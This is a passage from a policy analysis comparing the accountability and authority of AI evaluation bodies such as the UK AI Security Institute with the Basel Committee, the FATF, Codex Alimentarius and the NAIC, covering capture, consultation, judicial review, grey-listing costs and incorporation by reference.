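A British statute would have a more basic weakness. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, as the parliamentary committee acknowledges. Release conditions affect only companies that want to release a model in Britain, so they would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic was supplying it only to American organisations. If Britain ordered a company to hand over a model and the United States asked it to withhold the model, the company would have to choose which government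 to comply with. Under Drezner's theory, it would choose the one with the larger market.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making the UK AISI less dependent on early access. The institute would help set the requirements for firms that test AI used in critical national infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms that meet them. The government could then use those firms in its own purchasing, and developers who wanted to sell to it would presumably have to pass their tests.

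## The view that authority without law should be resisted

Under Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal, a developer could lose government business because its model failed a test that the UK AISI helped design and Parliament never discussed. Some lawyers and political scientists think no body should have that kind of influence unless a law grants it and sets its limits.

People who hold this view can agree that bodies with no legal powers gain authority, and they need not decide whether it comes from usefulness or from a powerful state. In Raz's terms, they accept that the authority is de facto but deny that it is legitimate. Their objection gets stronger as a body gains authority. A committee's private meetings hardly matter if ministers feel free to ignore its advice. But when a country loses its credit or a company loses its customers for ignoring the committee, the people who bear that loss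 have good reason to ask who made the decision and how they can challenge it.

### Power without the usual duties

In most democracies, a ministry needs authority from the legislature to make a binding rule. It usually has to publish a draft, consider objections and give reasons, and anyone the rule harms can ask a court whether the ministry acted lawfully. A body that only makes recommendations may have none of these duties, on the grounds that nobody has to follow it. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, call the result an accountability deficit. They use "global administrative law" for the rules and practices that could reduce it by making international bodies open their work to the public, hear those affected, give reasons, stay within the law and submit to review.

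The 1988 agreement on how much capital banks must hold illustrates the deficit. It came from the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors from about a dozen rich countries. Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, describe closed negotiations without public input, which ended in a rule that one commentator called a "fait accompli". More than 100 countries with no seat on the Committee also adopted the rule.

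Kingsbury and colleagues reject two defenses of such bodies. International lawyers have often said that the bodies answer to governments, which answer to voters, and specialists in national law have said that courts and parliaments can check whatever officials agree to abroad. Kingsbury and colleagues argue that some international bodies are too independent to count as mere agents of governments, and that their standards increasingly limit what national officials can decide.

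Cho and Kelly (2012), in *Promises and Perils of New Global Governance*, studied the financial networks that the G20 coordinated after the 2008 crisis. They broadly favour these networks but worry that national checks on them can fail. Regulators may spend years agreeing on a standard, and by the time a legislature sees it, they have put so much time and credibility into it that it is hard to reopen the debate. A legislature may play no part in later changes if its law adopts another body's document along with all future editions, as many American states do with manuals from the insurance commissioners' association.

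Experts may also end up deciding questions outside their expertise. Cho and Kelly point out that financial rules affect jobs, pensions and health care, and that bank supervisors are poorly placed to weigh these effects. Similarly, an AI evaluator may know better than anyone how much a model helps an amateur make a pathogen, but that knowledge does not settle how much of this risk the public should accept in exchange for a useful product.

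### The risk of capture

Regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they oversee, which lawyers and economists call capture. Cho and Kelly think international networks are especially exposed to it. These networks have few members, who often meet away from public view and in some cases move between government and industry. When a network decides by consensus, a lobby that wins over one regulator may gain a veto. If one country wants strict rules for hedge funds and another prefers softer ones, the industry only has to persuade the second to hold firm.

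The evidence of capture in banking is mixed. Lall (2009) uses research on capture to explain why Basel II, the Committee's 2004 replacement for the 1988 agreement, failed to make banks safer, and treats Basel II as an underlying cause of the financial crisis. *Transnational regulatory capture* (Young 2012) draws on archives and interviews with participants, and finds that lobbyists had unprecedented access but did not always get their way, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. Access to regulators alone is therefore weak evidence of capture.

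Unlike the Basel Committee, AI evaluators need the companies' permission to do their work. Critics fear a loss of impartiality, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) also warns of a weaker appetite for tougher enforcement. Capture could happen without any bad faith. An evaluator drafting a harsh report may wonder whether the developer will hand over its next model and soften a sentence, and nobody outside would be able to tell.

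### Consultation without a treaty

Barr and Miller agree that the Basel Committee began as a closed club, but argue that it became more accountable without a treaty requiring it to. Its first proposals for Basel II, published in June 1999, drew more than 200 comments. The second version drew 259 in 2001, and the third drew 187 in 2003. The Committee posted comments on its website. It also ran four studies of the proposals' likely effects, and more than 350 banks from over 40 countries took part.

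The final text differed from the early proposals on several contested points, including how much capital banks needed for loans to small businesses. Barr and Miller admit that they cannot tell how much the comments contributed to these changes. The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, had publicly opposed an earlier draft because of its effect on small firms, and his opposition may have had more influence than the comments.

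They also argue that opponents get a second chance at home, because a Basel standard binds nobody until a country writes it into its own rules. In 2003 American regulators asked the public how to apply the draft standard and what position to take in the negotiations. More than 25 of the 125 replies came from community organisations, whereas only one community group had answered the Committee's own 2001 consultation. The United States then decided to impose the new method only on its ten or so largest banks. It postponed even that after a study found that these banks would need to hold much less capital than regulators had expected.

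The EU had made the 1988 agreement law with little debate, but a parliamentary committee submitted 887 amendments to the directive on Basel II. Although the European Parliament had complained that such agreements came about "without any form of democratic mandate", it approved the directive.

So the second chance was real in the United States and, to a lesser extent, in the EU. It was worth less to countries that needed loans from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, since both lenders increasingly looked for adherence to Basel standards. Barr and Miller accept that the Committee owes those countries more openness and a say in its decisions. Consultation also mainly attracts people with the resources to take part. Cho and Kelly observe that comments to the Committee come almost exclusively from industry insiders, so a comment period may give lobbyists another way to influence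 it. Kingsbury and colleagues acknowledge a deeper worry, that treating these bodies as a form of public administration could lend legitimacy to whoever already holds power in them.

This reply fits AI evaluators only in part. An evaluator could easily consult on its test methods, or on what should count as a dangerous result. It could not consult on each new model, because it has only days or weeks and some of its findings would help attackers. No national rule-making follows its report, so there is no second chance to comment like the one American banks had. Customers can't object if a developer quietly delays a model on the evaluator's advice, nor can the public if the developer quietly ignores that advice.

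### A route to court

English judges have closed part of the gap themselves. The Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, founded in 1968, policed company takeovers for decades without a statute. In *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987), a company whose complaint the Panel had rejected asked the Court of Appeal to make the Panel reconsider. The court held that judges could review such a body if it was part of a system that performed public duties, was supported by public-law sanctions, had an obligation to act judicially, and did not get its power simply from the consent of those it governed. The challenge failed, according to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 15 notes on key cases*.

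In a later case, *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Guinness Plc*, Court of Appeal judges called the Panel part legislator, part referee and part disciplinary tribunal. They said the Panel had to set its own terms of reference because it had no statutory base.

The Datafin test works best against bodies whose authority comes from someone else, since the Panel was open to challenge partly because state sanctions backed it. An evaluator that developers invite in, and whose advice they may reject, looks much more like a body that rests on consent. The UK AISI belongs to a government department, which probably makes it easier to challenge than a private panel, but a court might find little to review in a technical report that changes nobody's legal position. It's unclear which country's courts would hear a case against an international forum of evaluators. The test is also vague.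 Administrative Law Matters' *Datafin Redux* quotes a later judge, Lord Justice Dyson, who thought one could fairly call it very broad, "not to say question-begging".

### Four tests for an AI review

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) makes more specific demands in response to the US government's framework for testing models before release, which the White House keeps secret. De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models and that some of the technical work must stay classified, but argues that the review should be a governance process with published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and accountability. Otherwise it is an exercise of discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics.

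| Test | What it would require of an evaluation body | Whether the body could do it without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | Say publicly which abilities trigger a review and what evidence counts, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will qualify | Yes |
| Bounded timelines | Set a maximum length, after which the release goes ahead unless the government invokes a specific legal power | It could promise a deadline, but nobody could enforce it |
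| Legible outcomes | End each review in one of five results (proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named legal power) and give written reasons | It could recommend any of the first four, but not impose them |
| Accountability | Show the developer the evidence and reasoning, allow an appeal to another authority, publish yearly figures on reviews and their results, and face consequences for failing to report | It could publish reasons and figures, but a binding appeal and real consequences need a law |

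De Mooy models the first test on export control. Governments have long published the encryption strength or chip performance at which a product needs a licence, while keeping their own methods of assessment secret. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a bill in the US Congress uses 10²⁶. De Mooy considers such a threshold useful for deciding which models to look at, but a poor measure of danger, since developers can add abilities after the main training run without crossing it. The threshold would need to be used with tests of dangerous abilities, and the reviewers would need the authority to update it.

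The deadline is harder to defend. It protects developers from a review that never ends, but evaluators who run out of time may miss a dangerous ability. If release is the default, the public bears the risk of slow testing. De Mooy's safeguard lets the government extend a restriction by naming a legal power and stating its reasons, but this helps only if such a power exists. Britain has no such power, and release is already the default there.

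### What a statute would change

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates several arrangements for overseeing AI on a four-point scale from strong to failing. The ratings are one author's judgments, but they suggest that a statute alone does not ensure accountability. The US Food and Drug Administration, which acts under a statute, gets the top mark for accountability. The paper rates the EU's AI Act as strained, one mark below the UK AISI, which has no statute but publishes reports and faces questions from members of Parliament. The Act relies heavily on companies to assess themselves, and by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named both of the national authorities it requires.

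A statute would clearly help with the mandate. Ministers created the UK AISI, and its remit changed twice in 15 months without legislation. Nobody has to tell Parliament when a developer refuses to let the institute test a model. A law could define the institute's purpose, require it to report refusals, and give developers and the public a way to appeal. The institute could adopt some of these practices voluntarily, as the Basel Committee did, but it could drop them when they became inconvenient.

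Giving evaluators legal power would probably not end their secrecy. Kingsbury and colleagues note that national law commonly sets lower standards of accountability for national security and for central banks. Evaluators who test for cyberattacks and biological weapons would have a strong claim to the same treatment. Legal power does not guarantee a hearing either. The UN Security Council can issue binding sanctions, and three Swedish citizens of Somali descent went to court in Europe after it targeted them, arguing that it had done so by mistake and without due process. Its sanctions committee later removed two of them from the list and created a procedure for others to seek removal, but they still had to ask a government to take up their case.

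A legal right to test models would make capture less likely in one respect, because evaluators would no longer need to fear losing access. But they would still come from the same small pool of specialists as the developers' staff, and might hope to work for the developers later. Oversight by courts and legislatures can also stay weak after a law passes. Congress passed a law authorising American bank regulators to seek common policies with their foreign counterparts, but Barr and Miller still describe congressional hearings as a rather weak form of control, partly because the Federal Reserve funds itself from interest on its securities.

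The objection is therefore right that a body cannot convincingly provide its own mandate or remedies, but it is less persuasive as a general case for legislation. Barr and Miller warn that heavy procedural requirements may also push negotiators into even more informal settings, where the public sees even less. If a law required the UK AISI to consult before warning a developer about a model, its staff could telephone the developer instead, leaving no document for anyone to challenge.

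## Why do countries follow standards that do not bind them? Evidence from banking and money laundering

Critics and defenders of bodies without legal power agree that governments often follow them, but there are two competing explanations. On the usefulness view, governments follow a standard because it is useful, so they would keep to it even when nobody would punish them for leaving, and would repair or drop it if it worked badly. On the borrowed-power view, they follow it because a powerful state or market could hurt them. The strongest governments would then depart from it whenever complying became too burdensome, weaker governments would comply most carefully where outsiders were looking, and a poor standard would last as long as powerful states wanted it.

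Banking and money laundering have long enough records to test these predictions, and most of the world has adopted the rules of the Basel Committee and the FATF in some form.

### The 1988 capital rule

The central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, founded the Basel Committee in 1974. According to *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* (2023), it now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions but no founding treaty or legal personality. Under its charter, the committee's decisions "do not have legal force".

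Its best-known rule concerns capital, which is roughly the money that a bank's owners have put in and the profits they have left there. Capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The 1988 agreement asked banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their loans and other assets, after weighting each one for risk:

capital needed = size of loan × risk weight × 8%

A loan of 100 million to a company had a weight of 100%, so the bank needed 8 million of capital. A mortgage of the same size had a weight of 50% and needed 4 million. A loan to the government of a rich country had a weight of zero and needed none.

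Capital is expensive, so a strict regulator puts its own banks at a disadvantage. If one country required only 4%, its banks could lend companies 200 million with 8 million of capital, while foreign rivals held to 8% could lend only 100 million. Its banks could also charge less for each loan. So although countries faced a coordination problem in agreeing on a common formula, applying the 8% minimum put their interests in conflict.

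American and British regulators settled that conflict by agreeing on a capital standard without the others. They announced it in January 1987, and foreign banks that wanted to do business in New York or London had reason to fear they would have to meet it too. Japan's banks had thin capital and were expanding fast abroad, but by December Japan had joined the rest of the Committee in publishing a joint proposal. This fits Simmons's argument that the dominant financial centres choose a rule and others react.

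Each member then wrote the agreement into its own rules. In 1989, American agencies issued guidelines and the European Community passed directives that bound all its members, including those without a seat on the Committee. Poland, which later joined the EU, still has no seat. According to *International organizations*, a page by the Polish regulator KNF, the Committee expects national supervisors to bring its guidelines into law.

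It is harder to say why more than 100 countries without a seat also adopted the 1988 rule. Usefulness probably mattered, since a small supervisory agency could apply the formula without designing its own. Pressure from international lenders also mattered, and a bank from a country with no recognised capital rule would have looked risky abroad. But adopting the rule did not always mean following it closely. *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* explains that members designed the standards for advanced banking systems, so many other countries applied them half-heartedly.

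### A standard that failed and survived

The 1988 rule had flaws that banks soon exploited. A bank needed as much capital for a loan to a sound company as for a loan to a struggling one, so it could take more risk without holding more capital. The rule also favoured short loans to banks in poorer countries. A 100 million loan to a bank in Thailand required 1.6 million of capital if it ran for less than a year and 8 million if it ran for longer. The economist Dani Rodrik argues that by encouraging short-term borrowing, the rule may have helped cause the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s.

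Basel II, the 2004 replacement for the 1988 rule, let large banks calculate risk weights with their own models and let others rely on credit ratings. Rodrik considers both choices mistakes that the crisis of 2007–2008 exposed, though most American banks were still using the 1988 rule when the crisis began in the United States. The legal scholar Rosa Lastra thinks the Committee is good at writing standards, and that the weakness is that no one enforces them. Rodrik's view implies that countries would have been safer with a better rule, while Lastra's implies that fewer countries were following the Committee's rule than their laws suggested.

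The Basel Committee gained members and influence after 2008, although on the usefulness view it should have lost followers. It admitted large emerging economies in 2009 and wrote a stricter package, Basel III, which G20 leaders endorsed in Seoul in November 2010.

*The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* attributes this survival partly to inertia. Replacing an informal network with a treaty organisation would have been much harder than amending its rules, just as a shared test can stay in use because switching is difficult. The paper also draws on the legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier, who argues that the arrangement suits the large jurisdictions, their banks and their regulators. They get a common rule that limits how lax their competitors can be, and because it isn't binding, they can loosen it when a domestic interest demands it. That explanation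 fits the borrowed-power view. But usefulness could also explain why governments kept the Committee while replacing its rules. After the crisis they needed to fix the rules together quickly, and no other forum had spent decades on the subject.

### Grades for national rules

In 2012 the Basel Committee began to grade its members on how closely their rules followed its standards. The government under review fills in a questionnaire, and a team of officials from other members compares its rules with the Basel text. A separate team and then two senior groups review the draft report before the Committee approves it. The reviewers give each part of the rules, and the rules as a whole, one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. They assess the regulations but not how well the supervisors do their work. A government with a poor grade has to report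 later on what it has corrected.

The grades are meant to discourage governments from departing from the standards. A government that breaks its word loses credibility in the next negotiation. Investors may take a bad grade as a sign of weak banks, and foreign regulators may impose extra requirements on those banks when they operate abroad.

The hardest test came in December 2014, when reviewers graded the EU's rules materially non-compliant. The most serious problem was an exemption that European legislators had adopted on purpose. For derivatives contracts with many companies, pension funds and governments, banks did not have to hold capital against the risk that the other party's credit would deteriorate. The EU kept both this exemption and a discount on capital for loans to small businesses, which reviewers had also criticised, and it extended the discount in 2019. European banks went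 on operating in New York and Singapore, and no foreign regulator publicly penalised them over the grade.

Switzerland and Singapore, which are smaller financial centres, by contrast changed parts of their rules during their reviews, and each received the top grade. On the five-step scale, a Basel standard seems costly for Singapore to ignore, while the EU follows it by default but departs from it when its legislators feel strongly enough.

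The United States has gone further. The Committee completed Basel III in December 2017 with rules that limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its required capital. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023 and estimated that it would raise capital requirements for the largest banks by about 16%. The banks campaigned against it. In September 2024 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a new version with an increase of about 9%. Years earlier, he and Miller had written in defence of the Committee's accountability.

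When the EU began to apply most of its version of the final Basel III standard in January 2025, the United States had not yet adopted its rule. That month Britain postponed its own version until January 2027 to see what the Americans would do. British regulators had helped write the standard and still thought it sound, but they did not want their banks to bear its cost while American banks escaped it. The Basel Committee's text gave all these governments a common starting point, but the American delay influenced when others acted on it.

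### How a country gets on the FATF's lists

The FATF has a stronger way to pressure countries than grades. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has issued 40 recommendations on the laws and checks that countries should have. Most countries are not members but belong to one of nine regional bodies that have promised to follow the same recommendations.

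Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, and Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe the route to the lists:

1. The FATF or a regional body sends a team, typically of five experts, with at least one each from law, finance and law enforcement. The team rates the country's laws against every recommendation. It also rates how well the system works in practice on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities convict launderers. The visit usually lasts about ten working days.
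2. The country comments on the draft report for several months. The members then settle the ratings at a plenary meeting, where the country can still argue for changes.
3. A country with many serious failings normally gets a year to correct them. The FATF can also review a country that refuses to take part or blocks timely publication of its report, and occasionally one that another country nominates.
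4. If the failings remain, the FATF works out an action plan with the country. A country whose leaders commit to the plan goes on the "grey list", and one that refuses goes on the blacklist.
5. The FATF publishes both lists in February, June and October. A country on the grey list that makes too little progress within a year risks moving to the blacklist.

The FATF can extend the deadlines, and members argue each case, so the result is never automatic. In February 2021 the grey list had 19 countries and territories, including Pakistan, Panama and the Cayman Islands, and the blacklist had only Iran and North Korea. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against blacklisted countries but not grey-listed ones, so any harm to grey-listed countries comes mainly from the reactions of banks and investors.

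### Laws against financing terrorism

The political scientist Julia Morse has made the main argument that the grey list changes what governments do. Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime. Unlike the FATF's recommendations, this order was legally binding. In a talk published by the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that many of the laws passed soon afterwards had big gaps, and that only about 20 countries had strong ones by 2009. The FATF introduced its current system of lists in February 2010. About six years later, more than 100 countries had strong laws.

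The timing alone doesn't prove that the lists caused the increase, since governments also received more technical help and G20 attention in those years. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) attributes a significant part of the increase to "market enforcement", in which banks move money away from listed countries and the loss pushes governments to legislate.

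Morse's explanation begins with bank regulation. Governments require banks to verify who their customers are and to examine risky ones more closely, and fines for failures in these checks came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. A bank with customers in many countries therefore needs to measure how risky each country is. The grey list is a clear measure that banks can easily add to their models, and regulators trust the body that produces it. Payments to a listed country then take longer and cost more, and some banks decide the business is no longer worth the trouble.

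In the Philippines, according to Morse, listing had little effect at first. Foreign banks cut their lending sharply when the FATF threatened to move the country to a more serious category. Money transfers from Filipinos abroad also became more expensive, and the companies that handled them lobbied for reform. In several other countries, banking associations pressed their governments for stricter regulation of their own industry, something they rarely do. Turkey was slow to change its law even though it was an FATF member, and the FATF threatened to suspend it.

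The two theories explain different parts of this chain. Banks use the list because it helps them judge customers, and regulators in the largest financial centres will fine them if they judge wrongly. The listed governments act because they want the banks to return. So much of the FATF's power comes from American and European bank regulators, and its skill is in giving banks a judgment they can act on.

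### How much a listing costs

Several economists have tried to measure what grey-listed countries lose. This is hard because the FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which investors might have left anyway.

Kida and Paetzold, writing for the International Monetary Fund, tried to remove this problem with lasso, a machine learning method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They used quarterly data on capital flows for 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, and 2,842 variables that might explain the flows, including interest rates, commodity prices and credit ratings. They ran lasso once to find the variables that predicted capital flows and again to find those that predicted listing. They then estimated the effect of listing while holding both sets constant.

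They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP around the time of listing, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 10.5%. In separate estimates, foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% of GDP or slightly more. The percentages refer to quarterly GDP, so a country that produces 100 billion a year, or 25 billion a quarter, would lose about 1.9 billion of inflows in a quarter.

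The estimate is somewhat fragile because it rests on few listings. Only 28 of the 81 countries in the final calculation had ever been listed, and periods of listing made up about 0.7% of the data. It also depends on how long a period counts as the listing. Kida and Paetzold used three quarters on each side of the announcement. The estimated loss fell to 4.8% of GDP with one quarter on each side and rose to 8.2% with four. A longer period captures investors who leave early or late, but also unrelated events. Inflows tended to recover after the initial fall. Some of the missing money may have moved into informal channels, although Kida and Paetzold concluded that most of the decline was real.

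Other studies found smaller or narrower effects. Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, used data through 2024 and estimated that bank and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. In the example above, that is 325 to 650 million a quarter. Banks often update their compliance software only when the FATF publishes its decision, so they also looked for a sudden break on that date and found that inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After the FATF removed a country from the list, only 40% to 70% of the loss was recovered, perhaps because rebuilding a relationship with a foreign bank takes longer than ending one. Collin, Cook and Soramäki, in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, counted messages on SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions. They found fewer payments into listed countries but limited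 evidence that trade suffered.

| Study | Countries and period | What it measured | Estimated change on listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues | Countries on the SWIFT network, 2004–2014 | Number of payments received | 7–10% fewer |
| Morse | 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Inflows to banks | 15–16% lower |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 countries, 28 of them listed, 2000–2017 | All capital inflows | Lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
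| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, 45 of them listed, mostly 2005–2022 | Bank and capital inflows | Lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Lagarda and Verastegui warn that estimates in this field change with the choice of countries and the definition of listing. Morse's figure, for example, is based on only ten listed countries because of missing data. In a larger sample with all 47 countries listed in that period, the fall in bank inflows is around 2% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A large effect is also doubtful because banks have to check many lists besides the FATF's. They also buy detailed profiles of individual customers from specialist companies, so they may learn little from a country's listing.

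On the whole, the evidence suggests that an FATF listing causes a moderate loss, greatest in developing countries that depend on foreign banks. The average loss may matter less for the FATF's authority than the loss finance ministers expect, because they decide whether to reform before they know how much a listing would cost. A minister who believes that foreign banks will leave has a reason to act even if most of them would have stayed. The FATF's authority therefore depends partly on its reputation, and it could weaken if governments came to think the threat was exaggerated.

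### A rival list and laws on paper

A large market may not be enough to make such a list work, though the borrowed-power view might suggest it is. The European Commission tried to issue its own list in 2019 but failed, as Zerden (2022) notes in a review of Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. The list named 23 places, including Saudi Arabia and four American territories. Washington and Riyadh objected, and within weeks the EU's member governments unanimously rejected the list, complaining about how the Commission had drawn it up.

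Supporters of the usefulness view can point to the FATF's process, which takes more than a year and lets a country argue its case before its peers. But the Commission had also offended two governments that could retaliate, whereas the FATF rarely lists a country that powerful. The episode fits both explanations, but it does show that a large market is not enough if the governments that control access to it will not back the judgment.

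Even where the FATF's lists change laws, they may not change much else. *The Money Laundry*, a 2011 book by the political scientist J. C. Sharman, examines why developing countries adopted rules against money laundering. According to the summary on the bookseller AbeBooks, blacklisting damaged these countries' reputations, their officials came to share the outlook of foreign colleagues, and international banks began to treat such rules as an indicator of a country's general risk. These countries then adopted the policy as a "functionally useless but symbolically valuable" way to reassure powerful outsiders. On this account, governments paid for the rules mainly to satisfy foreigners, which is what the borrowed-power view predicts for weaker states.

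Sharman and two colleagues, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson, later tested compliance by approaching banks as invented customers whose descriptions should have raised suspicion. Many banks offered their services anyway, and those in the leading financial centres were among the worst. The countries that benefit most from the FATF's reputation for rigour were therefore not especially good at making their own banks follow its rules.

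Until about 2012 the FATF mainly checked whether countries had the right laws. It then began to rate how well those laws worked, and a new round of evaluations that started in late 2025 gives still more weight to results. Countries that had got off the grey list by passing laws could therefore find themselves back on it. In Kida and Paetzold's tables, 11 of the 19 countries and territories on the grey list in February 2021 had been on a list before and had got off it. Some may have slipped back and others may have faced a tougher standard, but in either case their first reforms had not been enough. The studies of capital flows measure only what listing costs a country, and cannot show whether it reduces crime.

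### What an AI body shares with these cases

An AI evaluation body would have some advantages over the Basel Committee and the FATF. They have to influence most of the world's governments, which in turn supervise thousands of banks, whereas Belfield estimates that only five to ten companies matter in frontier AI. An evaluator can also test directly whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, whatever policy its developer has published. Reviewers who read a government's regulations may be satisfied by a law it never enforces. If evaluators can agree on a common test, they can compare companies more directly than Basel's reviewers can compare legal systems.

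That advantage disappears if developers run the tests themselves and send in the results. Basel II let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, and the Committee later had to limit how far those models could lower the requirement. An evaluator short of staff will also be tempted to rely on a company's figures, especially if the company knows its systems far better than any outsider.

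AI has no equivalent of the banks that react when the FATF lists a country. Banks react because their regulators may fine them for serving the wrong customers. A hospital that buys an AI model, or a cloud company that hosts one, generally faces no fine for ignoring an evaluator's warning about it. A government could create such a fine, or insurers could charge more to cover companies that use models with poor evaluation results. The evaluator would then need to publish a clear judgment, because a buyer cannot easily act on a long technical report. The FATF has thresholds for when members should consider listing a country, but most AI laws set no pass mark.

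An AI body would also face governments that are harder to pressure. The FATF is most effective against countries that have little say in its rules and need foreign banks, and Basel's grades influenced Singapore more than the EU. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which can shield a company from foreign pressure. A list that worried the Philippines might have much less effect on a developer whose government had decided to protect it.

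## How does one body's document become another body's law?

Basel and FATF standards take effect when each government rewrites them as national rules. Legislators can also skip the rewriting and pass a law that names the document and requires people to follow it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Many American states require builders to follow the National Electrical Code, a book of wiring rules that a private association publishes, so an electrician who breaks the code also breaks the law. Incorporation by reference takes a body to the fourth step of the scale without giving it any powers of its own, because the legal force comes entirely from the law that names its document.

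### Fixed editions and future ones

A law can adopt one edition of another body's document, or it can also adopt whatever editions the body publishes later. Lawyers call these static and dynamic incorporation, and dynamic incorporation gives the body far more power.

Suppose a law requires AI developers to run an institute's hacking test and withhold any model that exceeds the test's limit, which is 10% of tasks completed. The institute then publishes a new edition that lowers the limit to 5%. If the law cites the old edition, a developer can keep releasing a model that completes 7% of the tasks until the legislature updates the law. If the law cites the test "as amended", releasing that model becomes illegal on the day the new edition takes effect, although no legislator has voted on the change.

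American federal agencies may incorporate only a fixed edition of a standard, and they have to amend the regulation to adopt a later one. This keeps the decision with the agency, but the rules fall behind, and some workplace-safety regulations still cite editions from the 1960s. AI tests go out of date much faster, because developers may train models on the questions, or every new model may score close to the maximum. A legislature that names a fixed test could find it useless within a year, but if it adopts future editions in advance, it gives part of its job to an outside body.

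A law can also give a document less force. It may presume that anyone who follows the document has complied, while letting others show compliance another way, or it may require only that an agency or court consider the document.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of "regulatory interoperability" in which several countries write the same standard into their rules. Like a shared test, this saves companies work but makes the existing standard harder to replace. It also discourages companies from seeking out the country with the laxest rules.

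### Food standards and the 1995 trade agreement

The Codex Alimentarius is a collection of international food standards on matters such as additives, labelling and pesticide residues. The commission that writes it first met in 1963, under two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. Its members are governments, which usually decide by consensus. For three decades the standards were purely voluntary, and many governments never formally accepted them.

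That changed in January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) was founded with an agreement on food safety. The agreement was meant to stop governments from using health rules as an excuse to keep out foreign food. To distinguish genuine health rules from excuses, the negotiators chose the Codex. Under the agreement, a national measure that conforms to a Codex standard is "presumed to be consistent" with WTO law. A government that wants stricter protection needs a scientific justification. The agreement gives no edition or date for the standards, so the Codex commission can change the legal position of every WTO member by adopting a new standard.

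In the late 1980s the European Community banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which shut out much American beef. Scientific advisers to the Codex had found the residues safe if farmers used the hormones properly, but in 1991 the commission declined to adopt standards based on that finding. It adopted them in July 1995, six months after the WTO agreement took effect, by 33 votes to 29 with 7 abstentions. The scientific advice had changed little since 1991, so governments were mostly voting on a trade dispute. A narrow majority settled a question that the commission would normally have left open until members agreed.

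The comparison is an imperfect before-and-after test, because by 1991 the hormone dispute was already under way and trade negotiators were discussing a role for the Codex. But the pattern returned in 2012, when the commission adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67.

The United States took the European ban to the WTO in 1996. The first panel of judges treated the duty to base national rules on Codex standards as a duty to conform to them, which would have made voluntary standards close to compulsory. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading. The Europeans lost anyway, because they had not supported the ban with an adequate risk assessment. They kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States imposed extra tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year.

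A Codex standard had more effect in a dispute over which fish could be sold as sardines. The EU allowed the name for only one species, common in European waters, while the Codex let sellers use names such as "Peruvian sardines" for others. Peru relied on that standard in a WTO case under a related agreement, won in 2002, and the EU changed its rule the following year. Legal weight therefore made the Codex harder to ignore, but the EU was willing to accept the consequences when its voters cared enough about the subject.

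### The insurance commissioners' manual

American insurance regulation shows dynamic incorporation in more detail. Each state regulates insurance, and the state commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a private non-profit founded in 1871. The NAIC writes model laws, but no state has to pass them.

A string of insurance failures in the 1980s led members of Congress to consider federal regulation, and the NAIC responded with an accreditation programme. An accredited state must have laws on insurers' financial soundness that are substantially similar to the NAIC's, and enough staff to apply them. Outside reviewers visit about every five years, and a committee of commissioners decides. If a state is not accredited, other states need not accept its examinations of insurers. A company based there could face a separate examination in every state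 where it does business, which gives it a reason to lobby its own legislature to adopt the NAIC's laws. All fifty states are now accredited. As with the FATF's lists, the burden falls first on private companies, which then press their governments. The threat of a federal takeover probably also encouraged states to seek accreditation.

The NAIC also publishes an accounting manual that covers, for example, how insurers value the bonds they own. Many state laws adopt the manual along with its later revisions, so a new valuation method can take effect in those states without a vote in any legislature.

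Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that this breaches many state constitutions, because legislatures may not give away their power to make law, least of all to a private organisation. Most of the officials who vote on a revision come from other states, so the state's own voters, governor and legislature cannot remove them.

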